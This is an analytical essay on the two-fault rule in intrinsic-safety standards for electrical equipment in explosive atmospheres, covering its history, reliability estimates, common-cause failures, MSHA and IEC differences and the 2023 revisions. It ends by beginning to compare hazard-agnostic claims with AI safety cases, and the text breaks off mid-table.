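Research on intrinsic safety began with mine signalling. In 1915 British investigators were studying whether the spark from a battery-powered signal bell could ignite firedamp, the methane mixture found in coal mines. By 1936 Britain's factory inspectorate was certifying instruments for use around coke-oven gas. This early work was mainly about how strong a spark could safely be.

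The best account of the fault rule's origins is *An evaluation of the relative safety of U.S. mining explosion-protected equipment approval* (Calder, Snyder and Burr, 2017), which dates most of the detailed criteria to the late 1960s and the 1970s. The two-fault standards all define the "abnormal conditions" a circuit should survive as two faults, each of low probability.

The words "low probability" help explain why the modern standard distinguishes countable from non-countable faults. The distinction keeps the more likely failures out of the count without requiring anyone to estimate a probability.

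By 1979 two American testing organisations, Underwriters Laboratories and Factory Mutual, had similar approval standards for intrinsically safe equipment. Europe had its own standard, EN 50020, and the first IEC draft mostly followed European practice. Both sides accepted the two-fault rule. According to Calder and colleagues, the only important technical disagreement was over the safety factor. American standards applied a factor of 1.5 to the energy in the circuit, while the Europeans applied it to the voltage or current, which amounts to 2.25 on energy. The American experts thought this excessive but lost the argument. Level ic was added much later, when the IEC moved the old nL type into the standard.

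Most of the reasoning behind these criteria is lost, because the people involved have died or retired and their files have disappeared. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research agency for workplace safety, sponsored a search for the evidence behind particular criteria because the mine regulator wanted proof. Calder and colleagues traced the evidence for two. The higher temperature limits for small parts rest on tests in England and Germany, which showed that small components ignite a gas only when they are well above its published ignition temperature. The rule that a fuse may carry 1.7 times its rating has a weaker basis. English laboratories tested fuses more than 50 years ago, but the results varied too much to support a sound conclusion, so the fuse experts agreed on 1.7 as a cautious compromise.

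Calder and colleagues are not troubled by this. They find it hard to believe that so many experts from so many countries could be wrong, and they point out that the method has lasted. The experts' agreement deserves some weight, since engineers from rival traditions had to give up their own rules to reach it. But Calder was involved in the American side of the IEC's work, and the consensus is difficult to check because nobody can find the evidence behind it. The agreement shows that people who knew the equipment considered two faults cautious enough, but it doesn't show how cautious the rule is.

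### Attempts at a probability

A full estimate would need the probabilities that enough parts fail, that gas is present, that a spark occurs at that moment and that the spark ignites the gas. Researchers have measured the last most directly. Cawley's *Probability of Spark Ignition in Intrinsically Safe Circuits* reports US Bureau of Mines experiments in air with 8.3% methane, which established how the probability of ignition varies with current or voltage in resistive, inductive and capacitive circuits. These results show how dangerous a circuit is after its protection has failed, but not how often protection fails.

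SAFEC made an estimate for the protection itself, using the scale in IEC 61508, the control-system standard. This scale grades a safety function by its *safety integrity level* (SIL), and each level is ten times as demanding as the one before.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour in continuous use | Average time between them |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 110 years |
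| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

Wilday and colleagues report that a diode safety barrier, like the one between the tank and the control room, reached SIL 4, the highest level and one above the SIL 3 they proposed as the target for zone 0. This is probably the most relevant published result on the question, but it covers only random hardware failures, not design errors, bad batches of diodes or production mistakes.

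Even barriers that met SIL 4 would sometimes fail dangerously. A million of them in service would have about 9 to 88 dangerous failures a year, depending on where in the SIL 4 range they fell. Most of these failures would do no harm, because an explosion would still need gas and a spark.

#### What an accident-free record can show

SAFEC also tried to use the absence of explosions as evidence. A British manufacturer estimated that about 6,000 pressurized enclosures had been in use at any one time over 20 years, or roughly 1.05 billion hours of operation. The project partners knew of no explosion caused by pressurization failure.

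Only a small part of the billion hours counts as evidence, because an enclosure can cause an explosion only while gas is present. Wilday and colleagues put that at 0.32% of the time at the lower end of zone 1, which leaves 3.4 million useful hours. They then assumed an even chance of one explosion in the next 3.4 million hours, which gives 0.15 dangerous failures per million hours, or SIL 2. The same record would indicate SIL 3 if all the enclosures had been in the gassier part of zone 1, but only SIL 1 if they had been in zone 2.

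By the same arithmetic, the SIL 4 estimate for a barrier would be hard to confirm from experience. Half a failure in *N* hours is a rate of no more than 1 in 100 million per hour only if *N* is at least 50 million. This takes 5,700 device-years in permanent gas and about 1.8 million at the lower end of zone 1.

Calder and colleagues cite millions of hours of safe operation for equipment certified to the IEC's intrinsic safety criteria, in gases that ignite more easily than methane. Ten million hours with gas present would support a rate of about one dangerous failure in 20 million hours, which is SIL 3. That rate is good, but it can't distinguish equipment that survives two faults from equipment that survives one. They also repeat, without giving a calculation, a 1998 textbook's estimate that two-fault intrinsic safety is several orders of magnitude less likely to fail than an explosion-proof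 enclosure.

#### Faults that wait

Two faults can be present at the same time even if they occurred years apart. If one of the two diodes in a barrier fails open, the other keeps limiting the voltage and the sensor's signal looks normal, so the first fault can go unnoticed until the second occurs.

Calder and colleagues give the usual formula for a part with failure rate λ that nobody has checked for a time *t*. The probability that it has failed is proportional to

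1 − *e*^(−λ*t*).

SAFEC's figures can supply a rough value for λ. The project used a rate of 0.006 short-circuit failures per million hours for a diode and assumed that these were 15% of its failures, which gives a total of 0.04 failures per million hours. If a quarter of those, or 0.01 per million hours, are open circuits, each diode has about a 1 in 570 chance of having failed open after 20 years. If the diodes fail independently, the chance that both have failed open is about 1 in 325,000.

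If somebody could test each diode every year and replace the failed ones, the chance just before a test would be about 1 in 130 million, or 400 times smaller. The fault count is the same in both cases. IEC 60079-11 does not take time into account, and a two-fault design that goes unchecked for years can be less reliable than a one-fault design that somebody checks often. Calder and colleagues make a similar point about enclosures, which mines inspect regularly.

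### When faults share a cause

Multiplying two small fault probabilities is valid only if the faults are independent. The directive uses the word "independent" to describe the faults that equipment must survive, which does not guarantee that real faults will be independent.

The simplest correction is the *beta factor*, β, the share of a part's failures that come from a cause that disables its companions as well. If each of *k* parts has failed with probability *p*, the chance that all of them have is roughly

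β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)^*k*.

SAFEC assumed a β of 0.05 for a flow sensor and a pressure sensor whose contacts both had to stick. The same value for the two diodes would raise the chance that both have failed after 20 years from 1 in 325,000 to about 1 in 11,000. Failures from a shared cause would account for nearly all of the higher figure.

The effect on the three levels is more striking. The table repeats the earlier comparison, in which each fault is present one time in a thousand, and adds a version in which 5% of failures are shared. Each entry is the chance that the circuit is dangerous and gas is present at a given moment.

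| Circuit | Faults needed for danger | Independent faults | 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| ia in zone 0 | 3 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| ib in zone 1 | 2 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 200,000 |
| ic in zone 2 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 million |

The ia circuit in zone 0 is a thousand times safer than the ic circuit in zone 2 if faults are independent, but fifty times more dangerous if a modest fraction of them share a cause, because gas is always present in zone 0 and tolerating extra faults then adds little protection. For the two circuits to be equally safe, β, the fraction of faults that share a cause, would have to fall to about 0.1%.

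This toy model assumes that a shared cause always disables every part, and SAFEC's 5% was for a pair of sensors, not for diodes in a barrier. IEC 60079-11 also deals with several of the most obvious shared causes before any faults are counted, such as an overvoltage up to Um, a hot day or parts that all run too close to their ratings. That leaves shared causes that nobody listed, which could still disable several well-made parts.

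The calculation also suggests a reason to stop at two faults. With 5% sharing, going from two parts to three lowers the chance of losing them all by less than 2%. Requiring circuits to survive a third fault would add parts and cost, mostly to protect against coincidences that are already very unlikely. Spending the money on testing the parts or making them less alike would probably achieve more. The exception for two diode paths at level ia, which accepts individual tests in place of a third diode, is consistent with this.

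### Failure rates instead of counts

IEC 61508 considers how often a dangerous failure happens, which fault counting does not. Analog Devices' blog post for chip users, *Countable vs Non-countable Faults*, describes the aim of intrinsic safety as eliminating the explosion and that of IEC 61508 as making it acceptably improbable. This slightly overstates what intrinsic safety achieves, because the explosion is eliminated only for the faults that the assessor considers, and a third countable fault may still cause one.

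SAFEC's assessment of a pressurized enclosure is an example of the other method. A timer must keep the power to the equipment inside off until clean air has flushed out any gas. The analyst lists the parts, finds a failure rate for each in a reference book and estimates what fraction of the failures would be dangerous.

| Part | Dangerous failure | Per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Contactor | Stays energized | 0.400 |
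| Timing capacitor | Loses capacitance | 0.300 |
| Discriminator | Output stays high | 0.120 |
| Flow and pressure contacts | Both stay closed | 0.050 |
| Relay | Stays energized | 0.030 |
| Diode | Shorts | 0.006 |
| Timing resistor | Goes open or drifts up | 0.002 |
| Other resistor | Shorts or drifts down | 0.000 |

The total is 0.908 per million hours. With a test every six months, a fault goes undetected for three months on average, so the function is out of order about 0.2% of the time. This is SIL 2 on the IEC 61508 scale for functions that are rarely called on.

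In the last row, the analysts set the resistor's rate to zero and noted that a short was "not credible". This is the same judgement that makes an approved resistor infallible against shorting in IEC 60079-11. Much of the rest is judgement too. The 10% of contactor failures that count as dangerous is an assumption, and so is the β for the contacts. A failure-rate analysis still needs assumptions, but it makes them visible and lets other people change them.

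IEC 61508 also doesn't rely entirely on calculated failure probabilities. It caps a system's safety integrity level (SIL) according to its fault tolerance, so that optimistic failure data cannot inflate the result. For simple hardware in which fewer than 60% of failures are safe, the cap is SIL 1 with no fault tolerance, SIL 2 if the system survives one fault and SIL 3 if it survives two. For more complex hardware with the same fraction of safe failures, the cap is one level lower, which rules out any SIL without fault tolerance.

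These caps match the targets that SAFEC proposed for zones 2, 1 and 0. The targets were partly based on existing practice, so the match does not confirm that none, one and two are the right counts. Wilday and colleagues looked for values that fitted published risk criteria and that existing devices could achieve, reasoning that devices with no history of explosions must be good enough. The targets also depended on the risk criterion chosen. A yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 gives SIL 3 for zone 0, while the stricter 1 in 100,000, which earlier petroleum industry work had used, gives SIL 4.

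#### Trading faults for reliability

SAFEC then related the number of faults equipment can survive to safety integrity levels (SILs). If equipment survives too few faults for its zone, the manufacturer can add a safety device that meets a specified SIL, such as a unit that cuts the power to a motor when it stalls.

| Zone | Faults the equipment survives by itself | Safety function needed |
|---|---|---|
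| 0 | 2 | None |
| 0 | 1 | SIL 2 |
| 0 | 0 | SIL 3 |
| 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 0 | SIL 1 |
| 1 | Ignites gas in normal operation | SIL 2 |
| 2 | 0 | None |
| 2 | Ignites gas in normal operation | SIL 1 |

Tolerating a second fault is therefore treated as equivalent to a SIL 2 safety function in zone 0, while tolerating the first is equivalent to only a SIL 1 function in zone 1. There is no entry for zone 0 equipment that would ignite gas in normal operation, however good the safety device.

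The SAFEC project worked with the European committee drafting a standard on the reliability of safety devices, which presumably became EN 50495. BSI's *Safety devices required for the safe functioning of equipment* describes the scope of EN 50495 as electrical devices that keep equipment from becoming an ignition source, including those outside the hazardous area. SAFEC made an exception for devices that an existing standard already specifies in full, and it listed EN 50020 among those standards. An intrinsically safe barrier could therefore still be assessed by counting faults.

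Fault counting treats a pair of faults that might coincide once a century the same as a pair that might coincide once in a million years. It also ignores how many combinations of faults are possible. Ten parts can form 120 different trios and a hundred parts can form 161,700, yet an ia assessment ignores all of them. A calculation based on failure rates can account for these differences, along with test intervals and shared causes. But two competent analysts can choose different reference data and reach different levels, and a manufacturer who needs a better result can look for more favourable data. The IEC prevents this for integrated circuits by banning failure-rate arguments. Counting seems the better choice for a barrier with a dozen parts, since its crude answer is easy to check, but the case for it weakens as devices become more complicated.

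### Two faults per what?

The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which regulates American coal mines, also requires two faults to be considered but counts them differently. It has to approve electrical equipment for areas where methane may collect. Its own rules for intrinsic safety are the *Criteria for the Evaluation and Test of Intrinsically Safe Apparatus* (1995), known as ACRI2001.

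MSHA approves a system of connected devices as a whole and applies up to two faults anywhere in it, whereas the IEC approach applies two faults to each device. In the loop from the tank to the control room, the barrier's output ratings allow for two faults in the barrier, and the sensor must tolerate those ratings with two faults of its own. Calder, Snyder and Burr (2018) point out in *Intrinsically Safe Systems* that the loop can therefore have four faults and stay safe. With ten devices, the IEC approach would cover up to twenty faults, while MSHA's would still cover only two.

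"Safe with two faults" means little unless it is clear whether the faults are counted in each device or across the whole system. Counting by device adds safety, but its main advantage is that the owner can replace a sensor with another that has suitable ratings without reassessing the whole system.

The two sets of criteria also differ in many details. In *A Comparison of U.S. Mining Industry Criteria for Intrinsically Safe Apparatus*, Homce, Waynert and colleagues compared ACRI2001 with the American versions of the IEC standards for portable equipment. They found 28 topics on which MSHA seemed stricter and judged 11 of them substantive, but could not determine whether any of those 11 affected safety. They also found that both sets of criteria had been effective, judging by the records of mines in the United States, Australia and South Africa.

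MSHA's safety factor is more lenient than the IEC's. MSHA keeps the old American factor of 1.5 on energy, or about 1.22 on voltage, with zero or one fault. In an example from the 2017 paper, a 10 V circuit is allowed about 1,500 microfarads of capacitance under MSHA's factor and about 100 under the IEC's.

MSHA partly makes up for this by raising the supply voltage by 20%, while the IEC adds only the stated tolerance, normally 10%. Calder and colleagues think the IEC's larger safety factor more than offsets this difference. They are right for zero or one fault, where the combined voltage margin is 1.2 × 1.22 = 1.47 for MSHA and 1.1 × 1.5 = 1.65 for the IEC. But after two faults, both use a safety factor of 1.0. If the same supply rules apply there, MSHA's margin is 1.2 and the IEC's is 1.1, so the American rules are slightly stricter.

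### Would one fault do in a coal mine?

The question became practical when MSHA decided whether to accept outside standards. MSHA's *Testing, Evaluation, and Approval of Electric Motor-Driven Mine Equipment and Accessories* (2024), a final rule in force since January 2025, lets manufacturers use eight American standards from the 60079 series instead of MSHA's own requirements. For intrinsic safety, the rule accepts only level ia.

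Several companies and NIOSH had asked for more. The German manufacturer Eickhoff wrote that a typical intrinsically safe product for underground mining has protection level ib, and that the operator must switch it off when an explosive atmosphere develops. Matrix Design Group argued that coal mines are more like zone 1 or even zone 2, and don't operate continuously in zone 0 conditions. NIOSH suggested accepting the middle levels of protection where a mine monitors its ventilation and cuts the power automatically. On this view, ia is for the methane monitors and cap lamps that have to keep working when gas is present.

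According to Homce and colleagues, portable intrinsically safe equipment in Queensland mines must be ia where methane is likely to exceed 2%, but may be ib between 0.5% and 2%. Methane needs a concentration of about 5% to explode, so an ib device normally operates in air that cannot burn. The operator must post the boundaries underground, update the plan every shift and, at certain boundaries, install monitors that cut the power automatically. Monitoring the gas in effect replaces the circuit's protection against a second fault.

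MSHA replied that ib provides less protection than its existing rules, and that NIOSH's suggestion would require changes to other regulations. US law forbids MSHA to accept an alternative that protects miners less, and the research it relied on, by Calder and colleagues, had found only two-fault equipment equivalent. This answer is legally sound, but it doesn't address whether ib with gas monitoring would cause more explosions, and nobody in the exchange gave an estimate.

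MSHA has accepted that kind of trade-off elsewhere. Mine surveyors used to work with mechanical instruments, which pose no electrical risk, but these went out of production. A long legal dispute ended in 2013 with permission for certain mines to use battery-powered electronic instruments that had no explosion-protection certificate. The conditions included using them only when mining had stopped and monitoring the air continuously for methane. Calder and colleagues also mention the vented steel battery boxes that American mines allow, some weighing more than a tonne. Methane can drift into them freely, and a loose terminal could produce a spark far stronger than any in an intrinsically safe circuit.

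MSHA also rejected the IEC's own texts, as distinct from the American versions. It objected that the IEC does not require an independent body to verify compliance with related industrial standards, that its wiring rules don't match the US electrical code, and that its certification scheme audits factories every 18 months instead of at least four times a year. These objections are about whether the equipment in the mine matches the equipment on paper, not about how the IEC counts faults, and assuming more faults would not resolve them.

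The American standards that MSHA adopted correspond to the sixth edition of IEC 60079-11. The certification company Intertek (2026) lists a seventh American edition from January 2026, with an effective date of January 2029. MSHA has to review a new edition and make another rule before manufacturers can use it for approval, so for now American mines have two versions of the two-fault rule, neither of which is current.

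## What does the standard's failure model leave out?

The fault count covers only the failures that IEC 60079-11 recognises. The standard's *failure model* is its set of assumptions about which parts can fail, how, and how many at once. A circuit can meet every requirement for ia and still ignite gas in a way the model doesn't cover. The committee deliberately excluded some hazards and left others to separate standards. It also overlooked a few, and corrected some of these omissions in the 2023 edition.

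### Effects the assessor may ignore

The table lists effects that the Bureau of Indian Standards text lets the assessor disregard, with the reason where there is one.

| Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|
| Surges above the marked voltages, when rating semiconductors | None |
| Heat from an independent fault elsewhere, in normal cases | None |
| Transformer faults that would raise the output | None |
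| Self-heating of capacitors | None |
| Poor contact inside a switch | None |
| Differences between a part and its maker's figures | Safety factors make testing unnecessary |
| Current passing through an ordinary optical isolator | Known designs cannot pass enough to matter |

Surges are probably the most important omission. A barrier's Um is often 250 V, but lightning or switching a large motor can send thousands of volts down the same wires for a few microseconds. When rating a semiconductor at ia or ib, the assessor considers only the surges that a protective device lets through while it reacts, such as the current in a Zener diode before the fuse opens. At ic, the assessor considers those surges only in diode safety barriers.

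In eximentor's example, the barrier's fuse has a cold resistance of 11.34 ohms. A 2,500 V surge could drive nearly 220 A through it, seven times the peak that the assessor considers. That current might burn open both diodes of an ia barrier at once.

Other rules allow for surges, including those on the distances between conductors and on electronic voltage limiters. But the only surge requirement for a two-diode barrier is the pulse test, which simulates a blowing fuse, not a lightning strike.

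The rule on heat leaves a smaller gap. Suppose a failed chip warms a current-limiting resistor beside it by 30 °C. The assessor can normally ignore this heat if the resistor carries none of the chip's fault current, so the resistor's real margin could be smaller than the calculated one.

The standard treats a switch within its maker's specification as either open or closed, but real contacts can be in a state between the two. A contact with 20 ohms of resistance would dissipate 0.45 W in a tiny spot at 150 mA, but the assessor need not check its temperature.

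#### Figures taken on trust

IEC 60079-11 does not require anyone to verify that a part complies with industrial standards, with one exception for high-voltage tests of insulation. Notes throughout the text extend this rule to manufacturers' specifications for fuses, semiconductors, isolators and enamelled wire. If a battery charges inside the equipment, the hydrogen concentration around the electronics must normally stay at or below 2%, and the battery manufacturer's figure for this does not need to be checked either.

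The safety factors are supposed to make up for the lack of testing. For example, the assessor allows for a Zener diode's stated tolerance but need not add the further rise in its voltage as it warms up. This works well where the safety factor is 1.5, but less well at ic, and at ia after two countable faults, where a factor of 1.0 leaves no margin for the error.

If a part has no published figures, the laboratory measures ten unused samples and uses the worst result. This can easily miss a rare bad part. If 5% of the parts are much worse than the rest, ten samples have a 60% chance of including none of them.

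#### Protective parts that never fail

The standard exempts some protective parts from countable faults. For example, a signal isolator may need a Zener diode and a fuse to keep it within its rating. Because both parts are exempt, one diode is enough even at level ia, whereas the barrier between the tank and the control room needs two diodes and a routine test. A single diode is also enough to protect a circuit against a reversed battery.

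The difference may be justified, because if the isolator's diode fails, nothing dangerous happens until an overload also breaks down the isolation. But the standard doesn't make this argument, and at ia the assessor would otherwise have to consider two faults.

### Hazards left to other standards

IEC 60079-11 covers the design, construction and testing of equipment. Other parts of the series cover most of what happens to it afterwards: installation (IEC 60079-14), inspection and maintenance (IEC 60079-17), and repair (IEC 60079-19). In an article published by IECEx, Ron Sinclair of the British certification company SGS Baseefa writes that Part 14 deals with simple intrinsically safe systems, while complex ones also need IEC 60079-25.

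This division matters a great deal for Um. A barrier whose Um is below mains voltage needs a power supply whose voltage cannot exceed that Um. IEC 60079-14 specifies which supplies are suitable, and the installer has to fit one. If the installer fits an unsuitable supply, the loop can be dangerous even though the barrier's certificate is correct.

The 2023 edition also puts some responsibilities on installers and users:

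- **Fuses.** A mains fuse with less than the usual breaking capacity of 1,500 A is acceptable if the instructions state the largest current that the supply may deliver, so the installer has to check the supply.
- **Chargers and data readers.** Nobody has to assess an accessory under the standard if users connect it only outside the hazardous area. If the accessory is suitably marked and appears in the certificate and instructions, the manufacturer needn't state a Um for that connection. A worker who plugs in a different charger could damage a protective part and then carry the equipment back into the gas.

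The model also assumes ordinary air at a pressure between 60 and 110 kilopascals. Extra oxygen makes gas easier to ignite. The standard's hydrogen test mixture with 17% added oxygen takes the place of a safety factor of 1.5, so an oxygen leak on that scale could eliminate the entire safety factor.

The standard also requires little of the enclosure. Most intrinsically safe equipment is exempt from the general tests for impact, heat ageing and sunlight, unless the enclosure has to keep dirt away from conductors spaced at the reduced distances. The exemption makes sense because the circuit is safe in contact with gas, but a cracked enclosure can still let in water and dirt, and the standard distances have to be large enough to allow for them.

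### What the 2023 edition corrected

Sinclair counts 118 entries in the list of changes from the 2011 edition. Of these, 74 allow something new or relax a rule, 13 are minor, and 31 could make a previously compliant product non-compliant. The table lists some of those 31 changes and the reasons for them.

| Change | Reason |
|---|---|
| Catalytic gas sensors excluded for hydrogen | They can ignite it without electrical power |
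| Spark risk considered for some single lithium cells | Some have caused ignition when shorted |
| Separate checks on brief bursts of energy | Their ignition risk differs from that of a steady output |
| New formula for the temperature of wires | The old formula needed correcting |
| New requirements for supercapacitors | The standard lacked them |
| Unlisted resistor types lose countable status | Reorganisation of the text |

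Only some of these are discoveries about how explosions start. The wire formula was a calculation error, and supercapacitors, which store far more energy than ordinary capacitors, needed their own rules. At levels ia and ib, a short circuit inside a supercapacitor is now a non-countable fault, regardless of the part's quality.

#### Sensors that ignite the gas they measure

Many gas detectors contain a small bead coated with a catalyst, typically platinum or palladium. An electric current heats the bead, flammable gas burns on its surface, and the extra heat changes the resistance of a wire inside it. The detector converts this change into a gas reading.

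According to the Bureau of Indian Standards change notes, such sensors have ignited hydrogen without any electrical stimulus. The notes do not describe the experiments. Hydrogen can react with oxygen on these metals even at room temperature, and the reaction probably heated the bead until the surrounding gas ignited.

Burning one cubic centimetre of hydrogen releases about 10 joules, roughly half a million times the energy of the smallest spark that can ignite it. A bead releases that heat much more slowly than a spark releases its energy, but limiting the electrical energy does not stop it.

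This can happen without anything breaking, so requiring circuits to survive more faults would not have helped. Intrinsic safety limits electrical energy, but here the dangerous energy comes from the gas.

The standard no longer covers catalytic sensors for group IIC, or for group IIB equipment also meant for hydrogen. Manufacturers have to protect those sensors another way, such as with a flameproof housing that has a porous metal disc to let gas in but stop a flame from getting out. Catalytic sensors are still acceptable for other gases and for dust, provided the assessor includes the heat of the reaction when checking surface temperature, as many assessors already did before 2023.

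*Norme IEC 60079-11 de janvier 2023* (2025), a note from Ineris, the French national institute for industrial risks, puts this exclusion first in its list of the most important changes.

#### Lithium cells below 4.5 volts

The standard exempts most single battery cells below 4.5 V from spark testing at their terminals, if nobody changes them in the hazardous area. According to a note in the standard, a single cell has almost no inductance between its terminals, so the circuit is purely resistive, and the voltage is too low for a spark to break down the air between two electrodes.

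This fails for some lithium-ion cells because they can deliver an extremely high current when shorted. Even a short piece of wire has a little inductance *L*, and at a current *I* it stores an energy of

*E* = ½*LI*².

When the short opens, the energy stored in the wire's inductance can go into a spark. Ten centimetres of wire has an inductance of very roughly 0.1 microhenries. At 5 A it stores about 1.3 microjoules. At 28 A it would reach the limit of about 40 microjoules for coils in hydrogen, and at 50 A it would store 125 microjoules.

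According to the standard, experiments have produced ignition from cells below 4.5 V. It therefore excludes supercapacitors and lithium-ion cells with "a high short circuit current" from the exemption, and the assessor should consider their spark risk.

This correction is unfinished. The text doesn't define a high current, and according to a note, work on more specific proposals continues. Two assessors could reasonably treat the same cell differently, a kind of disagreement the fixed rules elsewhere in the standard are meant to prevent.

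The edition also tightened other battery tests. At ia and ib, the laboratory normally short-circuits three samples at each of three temperatures, then seven more at whichever temperature produced the hottest surface. If any cell explodes or catches fire in a short-circuit test, that type of cell is unacceptable at both levels.

#### Resistors that changed status

The standard treats carbon-composition resistors, and other types missing from its list, more strictly. They lose countable status and can no longer be relied on to limit their own temperature. A film resistor usually fails when its film cracks or burns away, which opens the circuit. A solid carbon body might instead change its resistance gradually or leave a conducting path, so a stricter rule is at least plausible.

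But the change notes give no such reason. They describe the new rule as a result of reorganising the requirements for components. A design could therefore stop complying even though no one had shown that it was dangerous.

### Rules that became looser

The most striking relaxation is that the 2023 edition allows controlled semiconductors to limit current at level ia as well. An example is a transistor with a circuit that turns it down when the current gets too high.

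An electronic limiter is attractive because it wastes less of the available power than a resistor. The 24 V, 150 mA supply described earlier can deliver at most 0.9 W through a resistor, but nearly 3.6 W through an ideal electronic limiter.

It also adds two ways to fail. Unlike an approved resistor, a transistor can fail as a short circuit. By fault count alone, an ia circuit would need three limiters in series so that one still worked after two had shorted.

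The limiter also takes time to react, so if the output is shorted, a burst of current can escape before the transistor limits it. The assessor now has to check both the steady output and the extra energy in that burst. The diodes in a diode safety barrier still need a fuse or resistors to protect them; a semiconductor limiter is not acceptable for this purpose.

Another relaxation, at ib, seems to exist because suitable test cells can be hard to get. The battery tests normally require the laboratory to remove or bypass any current-limiting device inside a cell, but some manufacturers may not supply cells without one. If such cells are unobtainable and the device interrupts the normal test, the laboratory may measure surface temperature with a short circuit of about 80 milliohms instead of at most 3, provided the cell did not explode or catch fire in the normal test.

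The link's resistance can greatly affect the current. A 4.2 V cell with an internal resistance of 20 milliohms would deliver about 183 A through a 3-milliohm link and 42 A through an 80-milliohm one. The assessor has to assume that a cell tested this way leaks, and the concession does not apply at ia.

### Rulings since 2023

Some questions came up only when people started using the new text. One concerned the digital potentiometer, a chip used in place of a resistor that is adjusted with a knob. It contains a chain of resistors and a set of electronic switches, and a stored number determines which switches are closed.

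A chip that keeps reading its memory while it operates is clearly a programmable component, so its failure is non-countable at ia and ib. But some digital potentiometers read their memory only once, at start-up, and then behave like ordinary resistors. If they counted as simple semiconductors, a designer could rely on them to set a safe current.

The IEC decided against this in Interpretation Sheet 3, in August 2024, on the grounds that memory is fundamental to what the chip does. A designer can still rely on a similar device if it meets three conditions:

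- The manufacturer sets its value permanently, for example by trimming it with a laser.
- It doesn't depend on reprogrammable memory or registers for that value.
- The user cannot change it.

The ruling seems sensible. If the stored number is wrong, the chip can select a dangerously low resistance even though none of its parts has broken, and the voltage and power ratings on a data sheet don't indicate how likely that is. But the IEC is considering requirements for such chips for the next edition, so the ruling may change.

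Interpretation Sheet 5, from September 2025, clarifies when a laboratory should start and stop measuring a burst of energy from an electronic limiter. Depending on the load, the voltage at the limiter can exceed its steady limit while the voltage at the output does not, so someone watching only the output could miss part of the energy. The measurement now starts when either the voltage at the limiter or the output current exceeds its limit, and stops when both are back below their limits.

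#### The 2026 documents

Two documents from 2026 concern Annex G, a set of charts that the 2023 edition added as another way to assess sparks. The charts cover circuits with both capacitance and inductance. The assessor plots the power source on them and compares it with a limit curve.

In May 2026, the IEC published Corrigendum 2, which adds a sentence to the clause on linear sources, such as a battery with a series resistor. The clause still didn't specify the current at which to plot the source's maximum voltage. In July, Interpretation Sheet 6 clarified that the assessor uses the point that combines the maximum voltage with the maximum current.

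A linear source cannot reach that point, so the choice is a cautious convention. The sheet gives two examples for hydrogen, both with an external inductance of 0.15 millihenries.

| Source | External capacitance (nF) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 19 V, 200 mA | 150 | Acceptable |
| 25 V, 300 mA | 100 | Not acceptable |

At 19 V, the standard's ordinary table permits up to 258 nanofarads, but that limit is for capacitance alone. A circuit that also has inductance can store energy in both.

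These rulings don't change the number of faults, but they show that people can still disagree about what the assessor has to calculate after applying those faults.

### Evidence from accidents

None of the explanations for the 31 stricter changes mentions an accident, recall or regulator's warning. The explanations for lithium cells and catalytic sensors each refer to a demonstration. Most of the explanations are only a sentence long, so an accident could have gone unmentioned.

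An explosion involving certified equipment could be caused by a broken rule or by a mistake in the standard's failure model. Suppose a repairer replaces a 3 W resistor with a 1 W one, which overheats and ignites the gas. The standard's assumptions were sound, but the equipment no longer met them. Better control of repairs would be a much better remedy than assessing equipment with more countable faults.

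The standard's failure model is wrong if a catalytic sensor ignites hydrogen while working as its certificate describes, or if short-circuiting an exempt lithium cell produces an igniting spark. An investigator who looked only for failed parts and missing approvals might find nothing, because the equipment could have complied with the 2011 edition.

Accident records also reveal such mistakes slowly, because only the hours with gas present count as evidence. The good safety records of mines in several countries are reassuring about commonly used equipment, but they provide little evidence about a new type of battery or about hydrogen, which ignites far more easily than methane. Experiments in explosive gas can reveal these problems much sooner.

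### How the committee revises the model

The best defence of the failure model is that anyone can read its assumptions and try to disprove them. For example, the committee gave a physical reason for exempting small cells, and experiments showed that the reason did not hold for some lithium-ion cells. A vaguer promise that batteries were "safe by design" would have been harder to refute.

The revision also drew on many people's criticism. According to Sinclair's article, the draft received more than 1,000 comments, and no one voted against the final version. TC 31, the technical committee that oversees the series, has asked for commented editions that explain the reasons for changes. These would help readers of the current list, who can learn that a demonstration took place but not who did it or how.

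Although the vote was unanimous, the final draft attracted about 100 further comments. The team planned to make suitable editorial corrections and keep the technical points for the next edition. The previous gap between editions was 12 years, although interpretation sheets can settle narrower questions in the meantime.

The list of changes also needed correcting. In June 2023, five months after the standard was published, IEC's *Corrigendum 1* (2023) replaced ten of the list's rows, including the one on brief surges above Um. The date of the next edition is uncertain because the IEC's online catalogue now gives the current edition's stability date as 2026, while the date given elsewhere is 2028.

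#### Equipment already in use

A new edition of the standard does not automatically remove old equipment from service. According to a note in the list of changes, the changes reflect current technological knowledge but "should not normally have an influence on equipment already placed on the market".

This is reasonable for most of the changes. Nobody needs to replace a sensor just because its type of resistor lost its status in a reorganisation. It is harder to defend for a catalytic sensor in a hydrogen plant, because a sensor made in 2020 works on the same chemistry as one made in 2024. The word "normally" allows exceptions, but the note doesn't identify any.

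New products can also follow the old rules for some time. Sinclair writes that the IECEx scheme accepts certification to both the current edition and the previous one. In Europe, the new text appeared as a European standard only in December 2024. Ineris reported in May 2025 that the standard had not yet been harmonised, the step that lets manufacturers use a standard to show compliance with EU law.

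Sinclair advised manufacturers not to wait for the European version, because under the ATEX directive they should use new technical knowledge as soon as possible. A manufacturer that knows about the hydrogen experiments therefore has a reason to stop relying on intrinsic safety for these sensors, even while it can still get a certificate to the 2011 edition.

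## What does this imply for claims that an AI system is safe whatever goes wrong?

Engineers in many industries write a *safety case* before they put a dangerous system into service, and some AI developers now do something similar. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for the most advanced AI, uses a standard definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The people responsible keep the safety case up to date from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

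A safety case is often a list of hazards with an argument that each one is under control. A *hazard-agnostic claim* is a single statement that the protection holds whatever causes the trouble, such as "No text in an incoming email can make this assistant send money." Intrinsic safety rests on a similar claim that a spark from a broken cable won't ignite the surrounding atmosphere, however the cable broke.

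Even so, the claim holds only within the standard's failure model, which answers four questions.

| Question | Answer for an ia circuit |
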